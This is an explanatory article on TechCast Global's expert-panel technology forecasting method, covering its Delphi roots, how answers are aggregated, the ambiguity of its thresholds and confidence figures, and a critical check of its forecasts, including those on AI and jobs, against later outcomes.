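# TechCast Global's expert-panel forecasting method and its critics

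## What is TechCast, and where did its method come from?

TechCast is a forecasting project that polls a panel of volunteer experts online about when new technologies will come into wide use. William E. Halal, a professor emeritus of management, technology and innovation at George Washington University, founded it and still speaks for it. Its customers are mainly companies and governments, which often have to commit money years before a technology has a market.

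Halal (2016), in *IT, Digital Economy, and Global Change*, presented a typical forecast. "Weak" AI, meaning software that handles particular tasks without matching general human intelligence, would replace routine knowledge work in about 2025, plus or minus six years, and its market would level off at about $700 billion. The most likely year, 2025, is the panel's combined estimate of when the technology will reach a set level of use, called the adoption threshold. The six years on either side are the error band, which runs from 2019 to 2031. The market size, $700 billion, is the yearly sales the experts expect once the market is saturated. The same slide included background data such as AI sales of $1 billion in 1993 and $36 billion by 2015, so the panel expected the market to grow roughly nineteenfold from its 2015 level.

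The AI forecast is rather vague about how much routine work would meet its threshold. Other forecasts in the same talk are more precise, such as half of the world being on the internet by 2019, plus or minus two years. Most TechCast forecasts also give the experts' confidence as a percentage.

### The Delphi method

Halal has repeatedly described this procedure as a version of the Delphi method, a way of polling experts that the RAND Corporation developed after the Second World War. RAND was then a new organisation, and its work for the US Air Force included technology forecasting. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a National Research Council committee study for two US defence offices, explains what was wrong with the older methods.

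The simplest way to get an expert forecast was to ask one expert, which left the forecast exposed to that person's bias. A committee gives more balance. Theodore von Karman chaired one for the Army Air Forces in 1945, and its report, *Toward New Horizons*, arguably began modern technology forecasting. But in a committee, a forceful member can push the others into changing their opinions. Discussion also brings up irrelevant information that still affects the answer. Members can also fall into groupthink, where pressure to conform keeps them from examining the problem properly.

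RAND's Delphi method consults a group of experts without holding a meeting. The experts fill in questionnaires separately, and none of them learns who gave which answer ("anonymity"). The organisers send back a summary of the answers and arguments, which is all the experts hear from one another ("controlled feedback"). The group's forecast is the median of the individual answers, so nobody has to negotiate a common text ("statistical group response").

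Suppose five experts expect a technology to arrive in 2020, 2022, 2025, 2030 and 2050. The median is the middle answer, 2025. The average is a little over 2029, because the 2050 answer raises it. If the most sceptical expert had written 2090 instead of 2050, the median would still be 2025.

In the first round, the experts give their estimates and reasons. The organisers collect the questionnaires, circulate an anonymous summary and ask whether anyone wants to change an answer, then repeat the exercise. They decide beforehand whether to stop after a certain number of rounds, when the experts agree, or when the answers stabilise. In an early RAND study of this kind, reported in 1964, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked participants to list scientific breakthroughs that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years.

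People who use the method expect the range of answers to shrink from round to round as the group approaches a correct view. A long-standing worry is that the range can also shrink because experts conform. In the example above, the expert who wrote 2050 might move to 2032 because another expert's argument was convincing, or just to avoid being the odd one out after seeing that everyone else chose an earlier date. The second-round figures would be the same either way. The National Research Council committee listed the emphasis on consensus as a potential disadvantage of Delphi, and noted that some researchers think the method suppresses valuable information for the sake of a representative group opinion. Anonymity probably helps, since experts can hold out without losing face, but seeing the summary still puts some pressure on them to conform.

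The committee also thought that Delphi surveys, which are cheap and quick and need no meeting, would suit a "persistent" forecasting system, whose operators keep updating the forecasts as new data come in. By then, Halal had been working on a similar system for about two decades.

### From the GW Forecast to TechCast

The project began as a survey by mail, the George Washington University Forecast of Emerging Technologies, or GW Forecast for short. Halal, Kull and Leffmann (1998), in *The George Washington University forecast of emerging technologies*, reported the results of four survey rounds over eight years, which puts the start at around 1990. (An online abstract of the paper carries the date 1999, but the volume, number and pages, 59, 1 and 89 to 110 of the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, belong to 1998.)

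Halal and colleagues found technologies to study by environmental scanning, which means watching many sources for early signs of change. They settled on 85 technologies in twelve fields, including energy, farming and food, computer software, materials and space. For each technology, respondents estimated the year it would occur, the probability that it would, the size of its potential market and which nation would lead in it. Later descriptions of TechCast omit the question about nations but include the other three in some form.

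Halal and colleagues called the GW Forecast a "Delphi-type" survey. In a Delphi study, each round is a step toward a single answer, whereas the GW Forecast's rounds were separate surveys, roughly two years apart on average. The researchers compared the rounds to see how far the estimates varied. They also sorted the technologies by decade and wrote a scenario for each of three decades. Halal has continued to build broad scenarios from the panel's dates.

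TechCast went online in 1998, according to the National Research Council, and remained a university project for some years. KMWorld's *The Future of the Future*, an undated column written from inside the project when the method was 15 years old, places it at the university's Institute for Knowledge & Innovation. Halal (2007), in *Forecasting the technology revolution*, presented the online version to business readers as an "improved Delphi method" and advised managers to build similar systems. In his 2008 book, *Technology's Promise*, Halal turned the panel's forecasts into a general picture of the early twenty-first century. The editor of the journal *Future Survey*, in an endorsement on Palgrave's page for the book, praises both the "authoritative forecasts of the TechCast Panel" and Halal's "skillful synthesis".

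A company had grown out of the project by the end of 2012. A speaker's notice in the Policy Studies Organization's *Dupont Summit 2012* (2012) lists TechCast LLC among Halal's affiliations, and by 2016 he was using the name TechCast Global. The second major report in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, Halal's *Forecasting the Technology Revolution* (2013), described TechCast as "an online Delphi system". It combined the separate forecasts into what he calls macro-forecasts, broad timetables for economic and social change. From these he expected the world economy to enter a new upswing in about 2015 and to reach "an advanced stage of development" in about 2020.

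Whether TechCast is a Delphi system is debatable. The National Research Council committee classified it as "expert sourcing", the use of prescreened experts on the web. TechCast's panel members can also enter estimates at any time, rather than in fixed rounds.

### The panel, the clients and the founder

The panel had about 100 members in the 2000s and, according to Halal's slides, 130 in 2016, when nine editors did the background research. Members are volunteers who either are invited or nominate themselves, and the National Research Council committee found that about half were foreign. Halal (2026) describes them as "CEOs, scientists, futurists, and other thought leaders", which suggests that the panel has many senior people but perhaps less specialist knowledge of any one technology.

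Descriptions of TechCast's clients give only categories. The National Research Council reported that the US government used TechCast. LiveForever.club's *TechCast Global*, a directory entry last updated in September 2021, lists "US and other governments, international institutions, and corporations" but names none of them. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor William E. Halal* page lists companies such as General Motors, IBM and AT&T, but these are companies Halal himself has consulted for. The directory entry also says the National Academies cited TechCast as one of the best foresight systems available. That is generous, since the Academies' committee examined only three systems and found that none met all its requirements.

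Before turning to forecasting, Halal studied engineering, economics and the social sciences at Purdue and Berkeley. According to Kosmos Journal, he had also been a major in the US Air Force, an aerospace engineer on the Apollo programme and a manager in Silicon Valley. He founded TechCast and has been its chairman and chief executive. He also wrote or was lead author of nearly everything of substance about it, including both journal reports and the book. The main outside account is the committee's 2010 chapter, but its diagrams of the process come from Halal.

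### From technologies to "global consciousness"

In 2010 TechCast had forecasts in 70 areas of technology. By 2016 the panel was also forecasting when social trends would occur. These forecasts still gave a year and a threshold, but had a score for social impact, from −10 to +10, instead of a market size. Halal's 2016 list includes 60 percent of the population living in cities in 2020 (+1), "water wars" reaching a threshold of three in 2028 (−2), and 30 percent of people sharing a global ethics by 2030 (+5).

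A third list covers wild cards, which in forecasting usually means unlikely events with large effects. The panel gave each a probability and an impact score, but the list has no dates. Nuclear war got 9 percent and −7, a global pandemic 16 percent and −4, and proof of the paranormal 12 percent and +2. Some entries hardly fit the definition. The panel gave energy weapons a 58 percent probability and an impact of only −1. It gave 51 percent to the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far outpaces human intelligence, and scored its impact at +2, below weather control. The probabilities are also hard to use without dates, because a 16 percent chance of a pandemic within five years is a very different forecast from a 16 percent chance within a century.

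The same slides list "global consciousness" as the last element of a scenario for 2020 to 2030, and it has since become Halal's main subject. In an interview for AFCEA's *On Point* during the COVID-19 pandemic, he argued that AI is automating knowledge work and that whatever lies beyond knowledge is by definition consciousness, meaning values, beliefs and purpose. TechCast was studying disinformation at the time, and Halal took the sheer amount of it as a sign that an "Age of Consciousness" had begun.

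Halal (2026) argues that the knowledge age should give way after 20 to 30 years, because the industrial age lasted 100 years, from 1850 to 1950, and the service economy lasted 50, to 2000. He puts the turning point at about 2020. Two intervals are very little to extrapolate from, and the boundaries of such ages are partly a matter of choice. Halal thinks the world still lacks global consciousness, a widespread understanding of the Earth as one fragile and interdependent system. The TechCast experts expect "some form" of it in about 2033, with a probability of 65 percent. Amplify Publishing Group's page for his latest book, *One World?*, gives the error band as five years either way.

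This forecast differs from the one about routine knowledge work because Halal's article gives no adoption threshold for "some form of Global Consciousness." Two people could look at the same world in 2038 and disagree about whether it had arrived, whereas sales and internet users can be counted, at least roughly. The experts also gave their estimate after reviewing the article's background data, which are largely Halal's own case for the idea.

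### Is TechCast still running?

Halal is certainly active. He signed a comment on the Millennium Project's website on 30 June 2025 with the TechCast name beside the university's. *One World?* came out on 4 August 2026, according to NetGalley's *One World?* (2026) listing, and the futurist Gerd Leonhard posted a video conversation with him that October, Leonhard (2026), in *AI Is Getting Smarter. But Is Humanity Getting Wiser?*

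The surveys are harder to date. *The Coming Internet* (Halal, 2020) reports an October 2020 poll of the TechCast experts on blockchain, online gaming and virtual reality. The experts expected a secure internet in about 2027. Halal's article of 29 January 2026 describes TechCast in the present tense, as a "virtual think tank", and contains its most recent published forecast, the one on global consciousness. Halal does not say when the panel made that forecast.

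## How does TechCast turn experts' answers into a forecast?

TechCast's staff choose a technology, set its adoption threshold and summarize the evidence before any expert answers a question. The experts read the summary and then enter their estimates on TechCast's website, which combines them automatically.

### What the experts read and enter

Halal's 2016 slides include a diagram of the process. TechCast's editors look for topics on the internet, in periodicals and academic literature, and through interviews and conferences. They write a background analysis of each technology, covering current adoption, market size, other people's forecasts, trends in its favor, and trends against it, such as high costs, political obstacles and social resistance.

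*Forecasts of AI and Future Jobs in 2030* (Halal, Kolber and Davies, 2016) includes a full background analysis for a survey on how AI would change employment in the OECD countries. TechCast's staff divided work into four kinds, added categories for unemployment and a guaranteed minimum income, and estimated each category's current share. In one source, routine work made up 44 percent of the US labour force in 2012. Because the figures from different sources added up to more than 100 percent, the staff adjusted them, which reduced routine work to about 35 percent. Shrinking every figure by the same proportion would have given about 39 percent, so the staff must also have used some judgement. Their estimate affects the results because the survey's largest change, an 18-point fall in routine work by 2030, starts from that 35 percent.

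The experts also read two short essays, an optimistic one by Halal and a pessimistic one by panel member Jonathan Kolber and TechCast editor Owen Davies. The analysis also quoted some of TechCast's earlier forecasts. One was that AI and robotics would replace 30 percent of routine knowledge work by about 2025. Halal's slide on the same subject leaves out the 30 percent threshold. So experts sometimes see what the panel thought about a related question before they give a new answer.

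After reading the analysis, the experts normally enter a year, a confidence level and a market size. They can explain their answers and, according to the National Research Council committee, comment on one another's predictions. TechCast asks them to concentrate on the fields they know best, so not everyone answers every question. Halal (2006) reported "about 50 or more data sets", presumably sets of answers to each question, when the panel had 100 members. Ten years later, 53 of 150 experts completed the jobs survey.

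Halal describes the experts' role as resolving the uncertainty that the data leave. His article for *The Futurist* has a case where readers can compare the data with the answer. It put alternative energy at 17 percent of world energy use, growing by 30 percent a year. If that share had really grown by 30 percent a year, it would have passed 30 percent in a little over two years, or by about 2008. TechCast's forecast was 2020, plus or minus five years, so the experts clearly did more than extend the trend. (The 17 percent probably included older sources such as hydropower, which were growing much more slowly than wind and solar.)

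The National Research Council committee found that each new entry updates the forecast immediately. In the same 2006 article, Halal gave two different intervals for how often the project repeats the process with its experts, "every few months" and "every year or so". The site most likely recalculates continuously, while the staff ask for new answers at longer intervals.

### The year and its threshold

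The most likely year is usually the year when a technology is most likely to reach 30 percent adoption. In his 2006 article, Halal gives the reason that new technologies "usually enter the mainstream" at this point. In a later article for myForesight, he calls 30 percent the critical level at which new markets usually take off. He presents this as a general observation and gives no data for it in either article.

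The threshold also varies a lot. The main chart in the 2006 article has "30% adoption level" in its heading, but it includes a Moon base, humans on Mars and contact with extraterrestrials, and none of these can be 30 percent adopted. The text of the article uses thresholds such as:

- 30 percent of the world's energy coming from alternative sources
- 30 percent of long flights using hypersonic planes
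- most security systems relying mainly on biometrics, such as fingerprints
- quantum computers being commercially available
- human life spans averaging 100 years
- a first "space cruiser" flying 50 to 100 miles above the Earth

Comparing the dates of two TechCast forecasts makes little sense without checking what each date refers to. The first flight of a new kind of aircraft is a single event, but airlines would have to replace much of their fleets before it could make 30 percent of long flights.

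The choice of percentage can move a date by years, even for a single technology. Adoption often follows an S-curve, which IEEE's *Technology forecasting* describes as a slow start, a period of rapid growth and then a slowdown as the technology nears a limit. Forecasters fit such curves to past data to estimate when a technology will reach a given share of its market. The simplest version is the logistic curve. If adoption grows at a rate r, the time it takes to go from a share a to a larger share b is:

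T = (1/r) × [ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a))]

At a growth rate of 0.3 a year, adoption rises by about 35 percent a year at the very beginning. The technology takes about 4.5 years to go from 10 to 30 percent adoption, and another 2.8 years to reach 50 percent. Two experts could agree completely about its future and still give dates more than seven years apart if one was thinking of 10 percent and the other of 50. At half the growth rate, the gap would be nearly 15 years. A clear threshold keeps this kind of false disagreement out of the forecast.

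Nothing special happens on the logistic curve at 30 percent. In the example, the technology gains 2.7 percentage points a year when it is at 10 percent, 6.3 at 30 percent and a maximum of 7.5 at 50 percent. Thirty percent is a reasonable definition of "mainstream", but a company that took "takeoff" literally and waited for it would have missed a good deal of the growth.

### Market size and confidence

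The market size is the sales expected at saturation. Halal rarely says that this is an annual figure, but he compares the total for all technologies with the size of the world economy, which is measured annually. The market size has no separate date. On the curve above, a technology needs about ten more years to get from 30 to 90 percent of its potential users, so sales in the most likely year should be well below the published market size.

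Halal and colleagues reported in 2016 that the saturated markets for about 50 technologies would average $1 trillion each. They added these up to $50 trillion of new economic growth over the next few decades, about as much as the world economy at the time. This is too simple, since many of the sales would replace existing ones, just as buying an electric car usually replaces buying a petrol car.

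The confidence figure is harder to define because the sources describe it both as a probability and as the experts' confidence in the forecast. For the GW Forecast, TechCast's predecessor, Halal and colleagues asked for the year of each advance and "its associated probability". By 2006 Halal was calling the figure the "Experts' Confidence" in the forecast. The National Research Council committee used both descriptions. In describing the survey, it said the experts give their confidence in their own forecasts, but in its summary it credited TechCast with quantifying "the probability of occurrence".

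An expert can be very sure that something will happen but have little idea when. They might give a cure for cancer a 95 percent chance of arriving eventually, but only a 30 percent chance of arriving within five years of any date they could name. An expert can also be fairly sure of the date but unsure of the outcome. For example, they might think that a new payment system has a 50 percent chance of catching on by 2030 and will otherwise fail for good.

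Suppose TechCast publishes a forecast of 2030, plus or minus three years, with 70 percent confidence. A client might read this as a 70 percent chance that the technology will arrive between 2027 and 2033. But if 70 percent is the chance that it ever arrives, and two thirds of the possible arrival dates fall within those years, the chance of arrival in that period is only about 47 percent. The figure could also just be a rating of how sure the experts feel, and not the probability of any particular event. Unless the survey form defines confidence, different experts have probably interpreted the term differently.

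### How the site combines the answers

Halal's articles for *The Futurist* and the *Journal of Futures Studies*, and the KMWorld column, all mention automatic aggregation, but none explains how TechCast calculates the "most likely year". They don't specify whether it is a mean or a median, whether better-qualified experts count for more, or how TechCast counts an expert who thinks the technology will never arrive. The term "most likely year" doesn't show which method is used either, since the average of many people's best guesses need not be, strictly, the most likely year.

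There are some hints that TechCast uses the mean. The KMWorld column gives the average standard deviation of the forecasts as 4.3 years, and people usually report standard deviations alongside means. The National Research Council committee referred to "average expert confidence". The 2016 jobs survey definitely used means, but for a special reason. Its respondents divided 100 percent among six categories, and the means of such answers always add up to 100, while medians may not.

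The jobs survey also shows how a few experts can affect a mean. The panel forecast that 8 percent of the labour force would be on a guaranteed minimum income, and the standard deviation of the experts' answers was 11 percentage points. No one can enter less than zero, so a spread that wide almost certainly means that a few experts entered very large shares and most entered less than 8 percent.

For dates, the treatment of "never" could matter more than the choice between mean and median. Imagine a panel of nine experts. Six of them answer 2026, 2028, 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2040, and the other three answer "never". (The six dates have a standard deviation of about five years, so this would be a fairly ordinary TechCast panel.)

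| Rule | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean of the six dates, ignoring "never" | about 2032 |
| Median of the six dates, ignoring "never" | 2031 |
| Median of all nine, with "never" later than any date | 2034 |
| Mean of all nine, with "never" entered as 2100 | about 2054 |

The last rule is bad because the result depends on an arbitrary year. Entering "never" as 2200 would move the forecast to about 2088. The median of all nine answers avoids this problem and includes the sceptics' answers. If two more experts joined and said "never", the median would move from 2034 to 2040. The mean of the dated answers would stay at 2032 however many more experts said "never".

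The confidence figure might warn a client about the sceptics, depending on what it measures. Suppose the six experts with dates all enter 80 percent, and the other three are 90 percent sure that the technology will never arrive. If TechCast asks experts how sure they are of their answers, the sceptics enter 90, and the panel's average rises to 83 percent. If it asks for the probability that the technology will arrive, they enter 10, and the average falls to 57 percent. In the first case, TechCast could publish "2032, with 83 percent confidence" for a technology that a third of its panel doesn't expect at all. Halal's descriptions don't show whether this has ever happened. It couldn't happen if the form has no way to enter "never", but then the sceptics would have to invent a date or skip the question.

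A continuously updated forecast changes with every new answer, but it will be slow to reflect new information if it keeps the old ones. If 50 experts have given dates averaging 2025, and ten more then react to bad news with dates averaging 2035, the mean of all 60 is still earlier than 2027. TechCast may replace or delete old answers when it surveys the panel again, but Halal's accounts don't mention it.

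Other expert panels publish more of this information. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a panel that answers monthly surveys about AI, has appendices on the survey questions, how pooled distributions are estimated, and the results for each question. If TechCast published the equivalent, an outsider could work out which of the four rules above it uses.

### Is it an "online Delphi"?

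In 2013 Halal called TechCast "an online Delphi system", and the label is partly right. TechCast collects judgements from experts who never meet, turns them into a single figure and reports the results back to the panel. But it differs from the original Delphi method in several ways.

| Feature | Original Delphi method | TechCast |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fixed rounds | Entries at any time, with repeated surveys |
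| Starting point | The experts' own estimates and reasons | A background analysis by the staff |
| Feedback | A summary from the organisers between rounds | Immediate results and other experts' comments |
| Anonymity | No expert learns who gave which answer | Not clear from the published accounts |
| Group forecast | Median | Probably the mean |

Dropping the fixed rounds makes TechCast much faster. The Delphi survey for the National Research Council's *Visionary Manufacturing Challenges for 2020* (1998) ran from February to July 1997. A TechCast client can see a new forecast as soon as an expert enters an estimate.

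The drawback is that TechCast may have no independent first answers. In a Delphi study, everyone completes the first round before seeing the others' answers, so if the experts conform later, the organisers can compare their final answers with their original ones. On TechCast, an expert who answers late may already have seen the current forecast and the comments. Suppose the early answers average 2025, and the later experts, who privately expect 2035, enter 2030 to avoid looking foolish. The forecast would then depend partly on who answered first. TechCast could prevent this by hiding the results from each expert until they have answered, but Halal's descriptions don't mention such a rule.

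The visible comments have the advantage that experts can read an objection in the words of the person who made it, rather than in an organiser's summary, and can reply to it. It is unclear whether they can also see who wrote it. Halal and his co-authors usually quote panel members without names, as "one TechCast participant" or "an expert". But the published jobs study names Kolber as both a TechCast expert and an author of the pessimistic essay, and the optimistic essay carries the name of TechCast's founder. If the panel saw those names, part of the briefing lacked Delphi's anonymity.

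The term "Delphi" now covers much more than RAND's original procedure. *Visionary Manufacturing Challenges for 2020* applies it to "a variety of group communication processes". In *Delphi method*, Zartha Sossa, Halal and Hernandez Zarta (2019) found that recent studies tended to use fewer rounds, and they also found modified versions such as "real-time spatial Delphi". TechCast most resembles real-time Delphi, in which an online tool replaces the separate rounds. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, such a tool can show experts the arguments behind other people's numbers and how many people have already answered.

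"Online Delphi" fairly describes TechCast's regular forecasts by that looser standard, although "real-time Delphi" would be more precise. The label doesn't guarantee that experts answer anonymously or that their first answers are independent. It fits the 2016 jobs survey less well, because Halal and colleagues reported a single set of answers from the 53 experts, with no second round. They called the results tentative until follow-up studies could confirm them.

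## How accurate have TechCast's forecasts been?

Halal's main accuracy claim is that TechCast's forecasts ten years ahead have an average error of about +1/−3 years. Halal and colleagues give this figure in the 2016 jobs study, citing Halal's 2013 journal report. The earlier claims, in KMWorld, cover the method's first 15 years. They are that forecasts varied by an average of three years either way, with an average standard deviation of 4.3 years, that "several" technologies had arrived roughly within three years of their forecast dates, and that the process had cut uncertainty from 100 percent to 20 or 30 percent.

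Some of these figures could look just as good if every forecast were wrong.

### What the figures measure

The standard deviation measures how closely the experts agree. If their answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds fall within 4.3 years of the average. Experts can agree closely on the wrong year, for example if they have all read the same misleading briefing.

The three-year variation seems to measure how much forecasts change from one survey to the next. Halal and colleagues estimated it by comparing the GW Forecast's survey rounds. The KMWorld column calls the results "replicable" and notes that the panel's membership and the technologies' prospects changed over the years. This is decent evidence that the forecasts don't depend much on who is on the panel, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong. For example, a panel might forecast a technology for 2005, then for 2007 when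 asked four years later, and then for 2008. These forecasts are within three years of each other, but the technology might still not exist in 2020.

Three years is also too large a difference to come from chance variation between panels. With 50 experts and a standard deviation of 4.3 years, the standard error of the average is about 0.6 years (4.3/√50), so two such panels would typically differ by less than a year. Most of the variation probably came from changes in the experts' opinions or in the background analyses.

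The uncertainty figure has no clear unit. Halal's 2016 slides define the status quo as 100 percent uncertainty, subtract 30 to 40 percent for the background data and another 30 to 40 percent for the expert survey, and end at about 30 percent. The arithmetic works only if both cuts are shares of the original 100. If the survey removed 35 percent of the uncertainty left after the background data, about 42 percent would remain. Uncertainty could be defined as the range of years a client considers possible, so that narrowing a 20-year range to six years would leave 30 percent, but a narrower range helps only if the technology arrives within it.

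The arrivals are the only evidence about real events, so it matters which forecasts Halal counted and who judged them. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, cite the 2013 report for "multiple annual validation studies". They say the assessment "apparently used expert opinions" to decide whether a technology had reached 30 percent adoption, but they don't identify the experts or give the number of forecasts. If the judges came from TechCast's staff or panel, TechCast was assessing its own forecasts.

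Kott and Perconti also print the error as +3/−1, the reverse of Halal's version. One is presumably a slip, but the difference matters in practice. A forecast of 2030 would suggest arrival between 2027 and 2031 under one version and between 2029 and 2033 under the other.

Counting only the technologies that have arrived would make almost any forecaster look good. Suppose TechCast had forecast 20 technologies for 2010, and by 2013 eight had arrived, all within three years of the forecast. Only 40 percent of the forecasts would have been right to within three years, but the 12 overdue technologies would add nothing to the average error because they have no arrival dates yet. The KMWorld column, the slides and the jobs study don't mention overdue forecasts. If the minus sign in +1/−3 means "early", leaving out overdue forecasts might explain why the late errors are smaller than the early ones.

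### How other technology forecasts have done

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter rule. As Kott and Perconti describe it, a forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon, on either side of the predicted year. For a ten-year forecast, that is plus or minus three years, about the same as TechCast's claimed error. Only 38 to 39 percent of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, and 14 percent of longer ones.

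If most of TechCast's ten-year forecasts were accurate to within three years, they were much better than the forecasts in this study. But the gap could also come from a difference in counting, because Fye's rule treats a forecast as a failure if the event never happens.

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This is a problem for TechCast, whose main product is a year chosen by experts. TechCast gives the experts trend data, which may help, but they still choose the date. The study also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

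New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger study that extended this work. Carie Mullins and a team at the Tauri Group, a US analysis firm, extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents for the Defense Department. They judged 2,092 precise enough to assess and could verify 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion, and six of the eight methods beat a theoretical random guess.

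The comparison with random guessing is questionable. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds the "null models" in this line of research unconvincing, although he chose the same researchers for a follow-up study because their methods were unusually transparent. A random guess is easy to define for a question with two possible answers, but much harder to define for a question about which year something will happen. Muehlhauser also warns that forecasters can score well by choosing easy questions. He would prefer to compare forecasts with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend.

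Some studies report much better results with looser rules. Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and had ten senior US Army scientists assess them. Their later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), puts the accuracy at 76 percent or better, depending on the definition. But a statement counted as entirely true if the system was on sale or in experimental use in any technologically developed country. A few working prototypes would rarely meet one of TechCast's adoption thresholds.

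Accuracy also varies by field. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. A panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, according to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). In computing and communications, though, about 80 percent were correct. TechCast's forecasts about information technology should therefore be among its most accurate.

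### Checking TechCast's dated forecasts

Some of TechCast's forecasts have a numerical threshold and a matching official statistic, so anyone can check them. The table uses four forecasts from Halal's 2016 slides and the alternative energy forecast from his 2006 article in *The Futurist*. The outcomes are rounded figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the OECD, the United Nations and the International Energy Agency.

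| Forecast | Starting level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Half the world online by 2019, ±2 years | About 43% in 2015 | Passed 50% in about 2018 |
| 10% unemployment in OECD countries by 2021, ±3 years | 7.3% in 2014 | Below 9% at its peak in 2020, then about 5% |
| 60% of people living in cities by 2020 | About 54% in 2014 | About 56% in 2020 |
| World population growth down to 1% a year by 2029 | About 1.2% in 2015 | Reached in about 2020 |
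| 30% of world energy from alternative sources by 2020, ±5 years | 17% in about 2006 | Still below 20% in the early 2020s |

The internet forecast was correct but easy to make. The share of people online had risen from 6.5 percent in 2000 to 43 percent in 2015, or about 2.4 percentage points a year. Extending that trend in a straight line would have given 50 percent in late 2018.

The unemployment forecast was wrong, even about the direction of change. Halal and colleagues noted that the OECD average had already fallen from 8.3 percent in 2010 to 7.3 percent in 2014. To reach 10 percent, it had to start rising again and go well above its level after the financial crisis. It stayed below that even during the pandemic. The experts were 61 percent confident. If that figure is a probability, about four in ten such forecasts should fail, so this miss alone doesn't show that they were overconfident.

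A straight-line projection would have been more accurate than the panel's forecast for cities. The urban share of the population was growing by about half a percentage point a year, which would have taken it to about 57 percent in 2020. The population forecast missed in the other direction, by about nine years. The slide's wording is only "1% pop gr", but it is hard to read as anything but 1 percent population growth. The energy forecast had the longest horizon of the five, about 14 years, and missed by a wide margin.

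One success out of five is a poor result, but five forecasts are too few to estimate TechCast's overall accuracy. Four of the five also concern social trends or energy, which forecasters in general have predicted less accurately than computing.

The economic forecasts are harder to score because they are vaguer. In 2013 Halal expected the world economy to enter a new upcycle in about 2015. Three years later, in the jobs study, he wrote that a 35-year growth cycle had begun on schedule. According to International Monetary Fund figures, the world economy grew by roughly 3 to 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, about as fast as in the three years before, and then shrank in 2020. A 35-year cycle could still be in a slow early phase, but then no data from its first decade could count against it. In *From Doom & Gloom to Optimism & Hope*, a later guest post on Gerd Leonhard's website, Halal expected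 a global boom in about 2025. World growth that year was again around 3 percent.

The wild cards can't be scored because they have no dates. In May 2016, Halal's slides put the probability of a global pandemic at 16 percent, and COVID-19 began less than four years later. If the panel meant 16 percent a year, the implied chance of a pandemic within four years was about 50 percent (1 − 0.84⁴). If it meant 16 percent over a decade, the implied chance was about 7 percent, and if it meant over a century, below 1 percent.

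If TechCast had set a shared deadline for its 22 wild cards, the whole list could have been used to test the panel's accuracy. Their probabilities add up to 5.9, so about six of them should have happened by the deadline if the panel was well calibrated. TechCast would also have needed to define events such as "Cyber Attack" and "Climate Shift" more precisely, since many people would say that both have already happened.

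### AI at work and human-level AI

TechCast forecast that AI would replace 30 percent of routine knowledge work by about 2025, with an error band that runs to 2031. It's therefore too early to call the forecast wrong, but we can ask whether it came true in its most likely year.

The answer depends on what "replace" means. Halal and colleagues put the forecast under a heading about a "30 Percent Decrease by 2025", so they apparently meant that people would do 30 percent less of this work. That is a much stricter test than 30 percent of office workers using AI. In August 2025, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed US workers about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Over a third used it at work. Workers as a whole used it for nearly 6 percent of their total hours, and it saved them less than 2 percent of that total.

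These figures cover all kinds of work, so the effect on routine knowledge work could be larger. Suppose routine knowledge work made up a fifth of all hours and nobody used generative AI for anything else. AI would then have assisted with nearly 30 percent of routine knowledge work but saved only about 8 percent of it. The true figure is probably lower, since programmers and researchers also use AI a lot. The survey left out robots and older kinds of automation, but if "replace" means that people no longer do the work, the forecast almost certainly didn't come true in 2025.

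The forecast could still come true by 2031. AI systems in late 2026 can do expert-level programming and mathematics, so lack of ability is no longer the obvious obstacle in much routine office work. Employers still have to give AI access to their systems, check its output and reorganize jobs around it.

TechCast's "takeoff" forecast has done better. In his guest post, written around the end of 2022, Halal expected AI to pass its "critical takeoff point" in about 2025, plus or minus two years. The US had reached that point by 2025 if takeoff means that 30 percent of workers use AI at least occasionally, but not if they must use it daily, since only about one in eight US employees told Gallup at the end of that year that they used AI every day. ChatGPT was already out when Halal wrote the post, which made the forecast easier. But by 2016 TechCast had already named 2025 as the year for AI in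 the workplace, and it deserves some credit for that, even though the forecast had a 12-year error band.

The $700 billion AI market forecast is hard to judge because it has no due date and Halal's slides don't specify what counts as an AI sale. It is too low compared with the research firm Gartner's estimate of nearly $1.5 trillion in worldwide AI spending for 2025, which included smartphones with AI chips. Sales of AI software alone were far smaller, so the forecast is quite possibly too high by that measure.

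The slides list human-level AI in about 2040 under "Highlights from Background Data", though it is often taken for a TechCast forecast. The panel's own forecast, about routine knowledge work, has a separate line. The confusion may come from *Future May Depend on Learning to Develop a Global Conscience*, Cooper's report of the talk for AFCEA, an association for defence communications. Cooper presents the 2040 date as Halal's own expectation, along with a prediction that a $1,000 computer would have the power of the brain by 2020, which the slides attribute to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Halal may have endorsed both dates when he spoke, but that wouldn't make either a panel result.

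The 2040 date was early compared with expert surveys at the time. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives medians of 2061 from a survey of AI researchers published in 2018 and 2047 from a 2023 survey by the same group. These surveys asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a harder standard to meet than AI "comparable to humans". Researchers' estimates have moved towards Halal's date, and rapid progress since 2023 makes a forecast of 2040 look much less bold than it did in 2016.

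### The 2016 study of jobs in 2030

The 53 experts in the jobs study by Halal and colleagues gave these averages for the OECD labour force in 2030:

| Category | Background estimate (2012) | Panel's mean for 2030 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
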